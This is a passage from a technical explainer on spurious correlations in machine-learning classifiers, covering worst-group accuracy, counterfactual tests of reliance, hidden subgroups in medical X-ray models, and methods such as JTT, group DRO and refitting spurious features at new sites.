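| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 53% |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 | 31% |

These are shares of the effect of the added updates. The frozen model may use plot and poster in quite different proportions, and the gates do not measure that. Training also produced part of the contrast directly, because when an instruction favoured spurious evidence, Chung and colleagues trained the model towards labels that another model had guessed from that evidence alone. The group names still seem to mean something, since the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity was 2.47 with meaningful groups and 1.08 with random ones.

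The size of a gate's response to an instruction is a poor measure of its effect on the predictions. On film posters and plots, changing the instruction moved the spurious gates slightly more than the core ones (0.47 versus 0.42). But when the instruction was to focus on core features, the predictions were less than half as sensitive to the spurious gates as to the core ones.

Chung and colleagues also report core and spurious "usage" ratios, which measure how often annotations in the dataset mark a kind of feature as core or spurious. These ratios are easy to mistake for a measure of the model, but they are calculated without one. In recordings of actors expressing emotions, for instance, surface appearance carried more information about the emotion than tiny facial movements did. Under neutral instructions, the adapted model was nevertheless more sensitive to its core gates (0.14) than to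 its spurious ones (0.11).

### Checking internal estimates against edited inputs

Internal and input-level estimates fail for different reasons. Editing an image can leave rough edges or an unnatural blank, while editing activations can remove too much or miss a second path from the feature to the output. If both methods attributed 60% of the logit to the background on the same images, that would be some evidence for the figure, though their errors could still make them agree by chance.

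Combining the two kinds of edit gives a stricter test. If swapping the backgrounds no longer changes CLIP's output once the location heads are removed, no other part of the network carries the background's effect. If removing the heads also leaves the output unchanged for birds on plain grey, the heads carry little else that matters for the task. Passing both tests would establish that the heads' contribution to the logit is the background's contribution, for images like those tested. The location heads that Gandelsman and colleagues found would fail the first test, because about half of the background effect remained after their removal.

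## How reliance differs between subgroups of the same data

A classifier applies the same weights to every input, but its features reinforce each other in some groups and conflict in others. In the invented score $2c + 3s$, where $c$ represents the bird and $s$ the background, a mallard adds 2 points. A lake background adds 3 more, for a total of 5, while a forest background subtracts 3, for a total of −1.

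In real networks the size of each term varies between photographs, so a conflict lowers a group's accuracy, but not to zero. The table shows the results Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 for standard training, with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or neutral. Its spurious features are mentions of eight kinds of people, such as women or Muslims, which combined with the two labels give 16 overlapping groups.

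| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 23.2 |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 48.4 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% | 16.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 36.5 |

The means weight each group by its share of the training data, so on Waterbirds, photographs in which bird and background match get 95% of the weight. Researchers still use the same networks to compare training methods, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

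### Worst groups in newer models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models without training them on the benchmarks. The best one reached 89.2% on its worst group in CelebA, compared with 46.9% for the ResNet-50. The comparison is not quite fair, because the CLIP-type models were not exposed to the skew in CelebA's training set, where few of the blond people are men.

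The second benchmark, UrbanCars, has two spurious features, the background and an added object. Each image shows a city car or a country car pasted onto an urban or rural scene, along with an urban or rural object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object type form eight groups. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups. Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.68), but size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05).

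| UrbanCars images | Rank correlation of accuracy with model size | With amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the added object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models mainly get better at exploiting context. That would explain the first column, but the correlation is positive in every row, so larger models did not tend to do worse even when both cues were misleading. The paper also reports only worst-group accuracy for UrbanCars, and a low score could partly mean that a model does not know which types of car count as urban.

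*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 37.9% for models that answer questions about images, tested on a benchmark of errors due to spurious correlations. This figure covers difficult cases and does not compare groups.

### Why a gap does not measure reliance

The drop from average to worst-group accuracy can be only loosely connected to a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations, although *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) expresses a common view when it calls a significant drop "a strong indicator of reliance on spurious correlations". For example, suppose the bird's contribution to the correct class varies between photographs, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the background adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

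| Case | Average bird term | Background term | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, conflicting | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy birds | 3 | ±1 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Hard birds | 1 | ±1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 47.7 |
| Background ignored, conflict group harder | 2 (matching), 0.5 (conflicting) | 0 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 28.6 |

The first two networks rely on the background equally, but one network's gap is twenty times the other's. The third network has a large gap even though it does not use the background at all.

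Some subgroups are harder to classify than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports on a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A network can miss a hard-to-see fracture without relying on a shortcut. Patient groups can also differ in which diseases they have. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group.

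The number of training images also matters. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a network could do worse on that group simply because it was trained on few examples of it, even if it has not learned to associate land with landbirds.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, try to isolate the part of the difficulty that comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network in the standard way and another with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Their statistic compares how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

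$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{standard network})}$$

Accuracy varies across groups by a similar amount in Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, with standard deviations of 12.7 and 11.1 points. But $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the predictions for the worst group slightly worse. Apparently, something other than the spurious correlation makes that group hard to classify.

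A low $K$ may also mean that reweighting worked poorly. MultiNLI has a $K$ of −0.15, yet Kirichenko and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy is about 12 points higher with group DRO than with standard training. Bell and colleagues also warn against comparing $K$ between image and text benchmarks, because $K$ depends on the network.

### Noise in small groups

If a network's accuracy on a group is $a$ and the group has $n$ test images, the standard error is

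$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 46.9% on them has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval from about 40% to 54%. Papers usually report the variation between training runs, which leaves out this sampling uncertainty because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more precise than the interval suggests, since both are tested on the same easy and hard images.

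Choosing the group with the lowest measured accuracy biases the result downward. If a network is truly 90% accurate on every group and is tested on 100 images from each, the standard error for each group is 3 points, and the lowest of four independent results will be about 87% on average. With 16 groups, it will be about 85%. A benchmark with more groups therefore tends to show a larger gap even when there is no real difference between them.

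### Changing the spurious feature within a group

A better test takes the images of one group, changes only the spurious feature, and measures how much the output moves. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use the change in predicted probability. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ inputs, the average is

$$R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \big|\,p(x_i) - p(x_i')\,\big|$$

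where $x_i'$ is the counterfactual copy of $x_i$. The network $2c + 3s$ is 100% accurate on two of its groups and 0% accurate on the other two, but $R_g$ is 0.72 in all four. Its groups differ in accuracy without differing in reliance.

Reliance measured this way can still differ between groups if the core evidence is stronger in some of them. For a pelican so clear that the bird term is 6, changing the background moves the probability by only 0.05, although it moves the logit by 6, as before. Reporting the changes in both probability and logit avoids mistaking strong core evidence for a weak response to the background.

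Kumar and colleagues applied the test to classifiers that judge the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's race as the spurious feature. GPT-3 rewrote the race-specific parts of each tweet. The method with the best average group accuracy relied on race more than standard training did, so its better accuracy did not come from ignoring race. The result depends on GPT-3 leaving the sentiment unchanged, which is difficult when the same words convey both dialect and tone.

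People can tell a tanker from a container ship mainly by its superstructure, the part above the deck, but a classifier may also use the hull. To test for this, Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, divide each ship into six parts and replace every possible combination of them with parts from another ship. They then repeat the swaps with ships of the same type and subtract the result, to correct for the damage done by cutting and pasting. This correction removes about two-thirds of the raw effect.

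Shortcuts were planted by grafting particular hulls onto ships so that the hull matched the label 90% of the time. Across 45 trained networks, the rate at which swapping the hull flipped the prediction correlated at −0.94 with worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rank networks by their reliance on the shortcut quite well when the task stays nearly the same. Comparing reliance across datasets, such as Waterbirds and NICO++, is harder because they also differ in difficulty.

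On ordinary ship photographs, the hull accounted for 46% of the corrected effect. When Mohammad and Younis gave a ship the hull of another type, the network chose the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, the superstructure's type 73% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases. The hull mostly affected the network's confidence, which does not show up in a count of its choices on these altered images.

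The sign of any change is also important to record. *BiasFlow* (2026) reports that erasing a feature direction changed accuracy in two CelebA groups by amounts that differed by 55.5 points. Because this figure is unsigned, it doesn't show whether the feature had been helping or hurting either group.

Training can also make a network look good on one particular test. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) points out that a network trained on one kind of counterfactual image will easily pass a test that uses the same kind.

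### Classes that spurious features help

So far the groups have differed in whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, but its role can also differ between classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the earlier Salient ImageNet annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with five neurons per class. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 counted as spurious, including all five neurons for 15 of the classes.

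Singla and colleagues then studied the errors of the network that supplied the neurons. For each of 324 classes with both kinds of neuron, they compared images the network correctly assigned to the class with images of other things it wrongly assigned to it.

In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less. For example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of what looked like a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the core neurons more and the spurious neurons less. In the remaining 223, the two kinds of activation were either both stronger or both weaker.

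In the 17 classes, the spurious neurons provided evidence against the network's errors but did not prevent them. Singla and colleagues therefore go a little too far in describing these as cases where spurious features corrected the mistakes of core features. The 84 classes are not conclusive either, because a picture of something else would naturally activate a class's core neurons less. Changing the neurons and rerunning the network would be a stronger test.

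The individual examples still give good reasons not to remove every spurious feature. In one photograph, most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the flame lets the network identify it. Another neuron, which seems to respond to mountains, is spurious for the alpine ibex, the marmot and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes. Deleting it to improve the first three classes would make the network worse at the other two. A more careful method would lower the neuron's weight only in the classes where it misleads. For the 15 classes with no core neuron among their top five, even that could remove most of the evidence the network has.

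Singla and colleagues also tried to reduce reliance during training by adding noise to the non-core regions in some batches of images and penalising sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy on images with noise in the non-core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall (74.4% before and 75.0% after). Part of the gain on noisy images may come from practice with noise, because the test used the same kind of alteration as the training.

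### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

All of these comparisons require someone to know the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for data that contains important unlabelled subgroups. Their best-known example is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. He then marked which test images showed a drain.

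| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. The positive predictive value is the fraction of its positive predictions that are correct. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The classifier was worst at finding untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

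The overall AUC is not quite consistent with the subgroup AUCs. If both subgroups had been compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two, 0.91, so the comparisons probably used different sets of images. The labels are also a problem because, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* notes, some images in this collection are labeled positive although doctors had already treated the patient. In such an image, the drain may be the clearest remaining sign of the disease.

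The gap between the subgroups does not by itself show that the classifier used the drain, since pneumothorax may be easier to see in the cases with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two datasets, classifiers gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, in men and women and in patients with and without the disease. This is better evidence, because a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax should not raise the score if the classifier uses only the lung. But those patients may differ from patients without drains in other ways, so editing the drain out of the image would be a more direct test.

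### Finding groups without labels

A network's mistakes can help find hidden groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second network with more weight on those examples. If the first network relies on the background, most of its mistakes will be conflict examples. JTT usually trains the first network only briefly, because with too much training it would memorise the conflict examples and stop getting them wrong.

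Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for JTT and for group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data. The last column gives JTT's improvement over standard training as a fraction of group DRO's improvement.

| Benchmark | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | Fraction of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 72% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
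| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 57% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96% |

JTT recovers much of the benefit, but it still uses a validation set with labelled groups to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network. Nearly all methods of this kind do the same.

Mohammad and Younis tested JTT and two related methods on ordinary ship photographs, where they had no group labels. None of the three measurably reduced the hull's share, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 4 points. Mohammad and Younis attribute this to the missing labels, because last-layer retraining with labels did reduce reliance on planted hulls. But the two experiments used different tasks. A planted hull causes errors in a definite set of images, while a natural hull may be useful evidence, which a method that looks for mistakes is unlikely to suppress.

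Clustering is the other main approach. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the feature vectors that enter the last layer to divide the images of each class into two to five clusters, then looked for clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so the method came close to finding the radiologist's subgroups. It failed on X-rays of arms and hands, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

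*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such methods can miss some subgroups. Training encourages networks to discard variation that does not matter for the task, so these subgroups may not form separate clusters. This is less of a problem for spurious features that the network uses, because it must encode them, than for differences such as poorer image quality, which can cause errors without leaving a clear trace in the features.

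Even with labels for every candidate feature, it can be hard to tell which ones are spurious. Kumar and colleagues estimated how much rotating a digit affects the label in a task where the true effect is 0. One estimator gave 0.02 when rotation and label were uncorrelated, 0.15 when they agreed in 90% of examples, and 0.27 when they agreed in 99%, so its error was largest when rotation best predicted the label. Their training method tolerates some of this error because, in their simplified analysis, the estimates only need to rank the core features sufficiently far above the spurious ones.

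### Several spurious features at once

Suppose 4,800 bird photographs have two spurious cues, the background and a caption. Each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other. Then exactly one cue disagrees with the label in 456 photographs, and both disagree in only 12.

The first network's weights determine which photographs JTT emphasises. If the bird adds 1 to the score of the correct class and each cue adds or subtracts 2, the cues cancel when they disagree, and the bird determines the prediction. The network misclassifies only the 12 photographs in which both cues conflict with the label, so JTT misses the 456 in which only one does. If the background instead has a weight of 3 and the caption a weight of 1, the network misclassifies all 240 photographs with a conflicting background. JTT then emphasises those photographs, but the caption still agrees with the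 label in 95% of them, so the second network can rely on the caption instead.

Zhiheng Li and colleagues, whom Sarridis and colleagues cite for UrbanCars, compare suppressing shortcuts to a game of Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one can amplify another. Clustering may have a similar problem, since a few large clusters can separate the images by the stronger cue while each cluster still mixes images that differ in the weaker one.

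More encouragingly, JTT did almost as well as group DRO on CivilComments, which has eight spurious features. This may be because mentions of different groups of people all tend to push the classifier towards "toxic", so the same kind of mistake reveals several of these features. In UrbanCars, by contrast, a city background can cancel the effect of a cow, so a network may classify the car correctly while relying on both.

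## What happens to reliance when the data distribution changes

A classifier may make more errors on new data for any of three reasons. Conflict examples may have become more common while the network stayed the same. The spurious feature may look different, so the network detects it less well. Or someone may have trained the network further, which changes its weights. The table shows the effect of each change on the bird classifier $2c + 3s$.

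| Situation | Agreement between bird and background | Score | Effect of swapping the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 95% | $2c + 3s$ | 6 | 95% |
| More conflict examples | 50% | $2c + 3s$ | 6 | 50% |
| Background registers at a third of its usual strength | 95% | $2c + s$ | 2 | 100% |
| Further training on balanced data | 95% | $3c + 2s$ | 4 | 100% |

In the second row, accuracy falls by 45 points and the background's variance share changes, but the network responds to birds and backgrounds exactly as before. In the third row, the weights are also the same, but the new backgrounds give a weaker signal, perhaps because the lakes are frozen. Pasting in some of the old backgrounds would distinguish the last two rows. The effect of a swap would return to 6 if only the lakes had changed, but stay at 4 if the weights had changed.

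Further training can quickly shift a classifier's reliance between features. In the bird example, the gradient formulas give a push of +0.37 on the bird weight and −0.36 on the background weight when the data is balanced. With 95% agreement, the push on the background weight is only −0.03.

### Accuracy when conflict examples become more common

Let $q$ be the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If a classifier has accuracy $A$ on those examples and $B$ on conflict examples, its overall accuracy is

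$$qA + (1-q)B$$

Suppose one model has $A = 99\%$ and $B = 75\%$, and another has $A = 94\%$ and $B = 93\%$. These figures are invented, but the difference between the models is close to the change that last-layer retraining produces on Waterbirds.

| Agreement ($q$) | Model with 99% and 75% | Model with 94% and 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| 78% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
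| 5% | 76.2% | 93.1% |

The first model is better only if $75 + 24q > 93 + q$, that is, if $q$ exceeds 18/23, or about 78%. Choosing between the two requires an estimate of $q$, how often the cue will hold where people use the classifier.

The formula assumes that $A$ and $B$ stay the same. If the birds at the new site are farther from the camera, both will probably fall. One can check by measuring $A$ and $B$ at the old site and predicting the accuracy for the new $q$. If the real accuracy is much lower than predicted, something besides the number of conflict examples has changed.

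$B$ can be measured directly with the dog pictures in *Spawrious*, which were generated with a text-to-image model. In the easiest version, each of four breeds has its own background in 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another, and the remaining images share a neutral background. In the test set, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed, so $q$ is 0. A ResNet-18 with standard training scored 72.2%. It would have scored 0% from the background alone, so it must also have used the dogs. In the hardest version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds in the test set. Accuracy on this version was 47.0%.

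### The squared error that a spurious feature adds

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide a model's error on new data into two parts. Let $h$ be the prediction, $y$ the correct value, and $\bar h$ the average prediction over all new inputs with the same core feature. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big]$$

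The last term is the squared error that variation in the spurious feature adds. The equation holds if the spurious feature gives no information about $y$ in the new data beyond what the core feature gives.

The bird example meets this condition at any level of agreement, because the bird alone determines the label. Dividing the score by 5 gives the prediction $0.4c + 0.6s$, which equals the label when bird and background match.

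| Agreement | Error of the averaged prediction | Error added by the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.720 |
| 5% | 1.300 | 0.068 | 1.368 |

The total error is 19 times as large at 5% agreement as at 95%, but the added error is the same. At 5%, nearly all waterbirds appear on land, so averaging over their backgrounds includes the misleading evidence in $\bar h$. The last term therefore measures how much predictions vary with the background, which can be far less than the error it causes.

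Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will come closer to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving that order does not affect them. But it changes 23 of the models' 59 input features. The $R^2$ of a model using all 59 features fell from 0.85 on the original functions to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model limited to the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 on both.

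The network and the correct answers stayed the same, and only the features changed. Tanaka and colleagues then retrained the model with a stretched copy of every training function. On functions stretched in other ways, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.58, while on the originals it fell from 0.85 to 0.75. Adding the same number of new, unstretched functions barely helped, because more data of the familiar kind did not penalize the use of fragile features.

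### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how classifiers perform on new data, because they differ in both patients and equipment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

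A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It could have learned to recognise the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources, often helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

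The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana. The hospital cue is the same for every patient in one hospital, so it cannot help rank them. The AUC of 0.931 came from comparing patients across hospitals, so the drop to 0.815 doesn't mean that the network diagnosed patients worse in Indiana.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether the cue also makes a network worse. They trained networks on 10,000 patients from each of the two sources, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varying how they divided the cases between the sources.

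| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better cue for pneumonia, results improved at the hospitals in the training data and worsened in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the cue makes the classifier slower to learn real signs of disease.

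*The Case for Local AI Development*, which concerns lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, notes that diagnostic systems do worse when patients differ from those in the training data. But training at a single hospital does not rule out spurious cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from inpatient ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department an X-ray came from could serve as a cue for pneumonia.

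Early COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a common kind of training set, in which all positive X-rays came from one source and all negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this set lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the loss remained when only X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

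DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. X-rays carry markers that show the left or right side of the body, and the marker style differed between the sources. In one pair of images, giving the negative X-ray the positive one's marker raised its logit by 13.85, enough to move a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist there too. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of the team's datasets, so some of the performance that remained in the external test may also have come from a shortcut. The team concludes that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shortcuts present in both datasets contributed.

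Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one possible shortcut. They showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

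### Demographic gaps that return at new sites

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied shortcuts based on age, race and sex. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital and tested them on five datasets from elsewhere. Standard networks missed disease more often in some groups than in others, with differences of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Methods such as group DRO nearly closed these gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance.

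Closing a gap in Boston often did not close it elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap at the new sites was negative in five and weakly positive in three. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs paired with age to −0.50 for collapsed lung paired with the combination of sex and race.

Yang and colleagues explain such changes by following each group separately. A network trained in California wrongly classified men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. The weights had not changed, so the network had not learned a new shortcut. Error rates alone cannot show whether it already relied on a cue that was harmless in California or whether the new images of women were harder to read.

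Picking a network that encoded little demographic information worked better for use at other sites than picking one with a small gap in Boston. A network that doesn't encode a person's race cannot use it at any site. A small gap can come from two biases that happen to cancel at one site but may not cancel at the next.

The problem also affects newer models trained on images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five international datasets. These differences were larger than in radiologists' diagnoses. The model also encoded more demographic information than radiologists could infer from the images, though this alone doesn't prove that it used the information.

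### Why accuracy on familiar data does not settle the mixture

When the spurious and intended features agree on 95% of examples, a one-point difference in $A$, the accuracy on those examples, offsets a 19-point difference in $B$, the accuracy on the rest. A model with $A$ = 99% and $B$ = 75% and another with $A$ = 98% and $B$ = 94% therefore both score 97.8% overall. If agreement drops to 5%, they score 76.2% and 94.2%. Standard training optimises the average, so it does little to favour the second model, and small differences in the starting weights or the order of the examples may determine which kind of model results. For instance, BERT's scores on the HANS test varied widely between training runs on the same data.

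*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) reports a larger comparison. In one of its datasets, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which differ in staining and imaging. Among networks that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (guessing) to 95%. The spread remained after averaging ten runs of each kind of network, so random differences between runs were not the only cause. Heavy image augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

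### Accuracy on the line and on the wrong line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. On most pairs of datasets, though not on Camelyon17, the results fell close to a straight line after they stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. $R^2$ was 0.997 for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet's, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

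This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Models usually did worse on the unfamiliar data, but the model that did best on familiar data also did best there. Models with a higher $A$ also had a higher $B$, as happens when models differ mainly in how well they recognise everything. Most of these datasets had no single cue that reversed, so models had less opportunity to improve on familiar data by relying on such a cue.

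In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which networks with higher accuracy on the original distribution tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted one. They trained more than 400 networks on a version of the satellite images in which the region of the world predicts the label. In some runs, they also corrupted each label with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Training accuracy | Relation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy |
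|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | Positive |
| Noisy | 100% | Negative |
| Noisy | Below 100% | Positive but weaker |

A wrong label contradicts the core feature, so a network can fit it only by using other details of the image. Each detail has little effect on familiar data, but a change of site can shift many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In a simplified case, the classifier gives $k$ irrelevant features a weight of size $w$ each, and the new site shifts every one of them against its weight by an average of $\gamma$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $C$ is the highest score of any example and $C \leq kw\gamma$, the probability that an example with a positive score ends up with a negative one is at least

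$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,\big(\gamma - C/(kw)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If a classifier has 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 and its highest score is 1, an average shift of 0.2 per feature, with a standard deviation of 1, lowers scores by 2 on average. The probability that a score falls by more than 1 is then at least 99.3%. With only 100 such features, the average drop would be 0.2.

More training data can make a classifier less accurate when the distribution changes. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on unfamiliar data, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

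Without label noise, spurious correlations were not enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. This finding covers networks that differ only in their design and ordinary training settings. Methods that deliberately change how much a classifier relies on spurious and intended features can trade one accuracy for the other even with clean labels, as last-layer retraining does on Waterbirds.

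### Refitting the spurious feature at the new site

Removing a spurious feature also discards whatever it could contribute at the new site. If waterbirds there usually appear on land, a land background is good evidence for a waterbird, as long as the classifier reverses the sign of its background weight. With labelled images from the new site, one can simply refit that weight. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to do it without labels:

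1. Train on data from several sources, and separate features whose relation to the label is stable from those whose relation varies.
2. Calibrate the classifier that uses only the stable features, so that its predictions of 80% are right 80% of the time.
3. Use this classifier to give each unlabelled image from the new site a provisional label.
4. Fit a second classifier that predicts the provisional labels from the unstable features.
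5. Correct the second classifier for mistakes in the provisional labels, and combine the two.

If $\hat Y$ is the provisional label, $U$ the unstable feature, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ the accuracies of the provisional labels on the two classes, the correction is

$$P(Y=1\mid U) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

If the provisional labels are right for 80% of each class, and 30% of the photographs with water are labeled "waterbird", the corrected figure is $(0.3 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6$, or about 17%. Water is therefore stronger evidence against a waterbird at this site than the raw 30% suggests. The last step adds the logits of the two classifiers and subtracts the logit of the class's overall frequency, because both classifiers include it.

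The method works only if the stable features keep the same relation to the label at the new site and predict it better than chance. The stable and unstable features must also be independent within each class. Finally, the method needs enough unlabelled images, and more of them if the stable classifier is weak. When the provisional labels are 80% accurate, each image is worth about 0.6 of a correctly labelled one.

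Obtaining a stable classifier is probably the hardest part. If it still uses the background a little, its provisional labels will partly follow the background, and the second classifier will relearn the old association. The method also helps little when the core feature already determines the label, as in Waterbirds, unless the network recognises that feature poorly.

In a simulation, the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training sources, but only 10% at the new site. Accuracy there was 9.9% with standard training, 74.9% with a method that uses only stable features, and 89.2% with refitting. Reversing the unstable feature alone gives 90%, so the stable feature helped mainly by revealing that the unstable feature's relation to the label had reversed.

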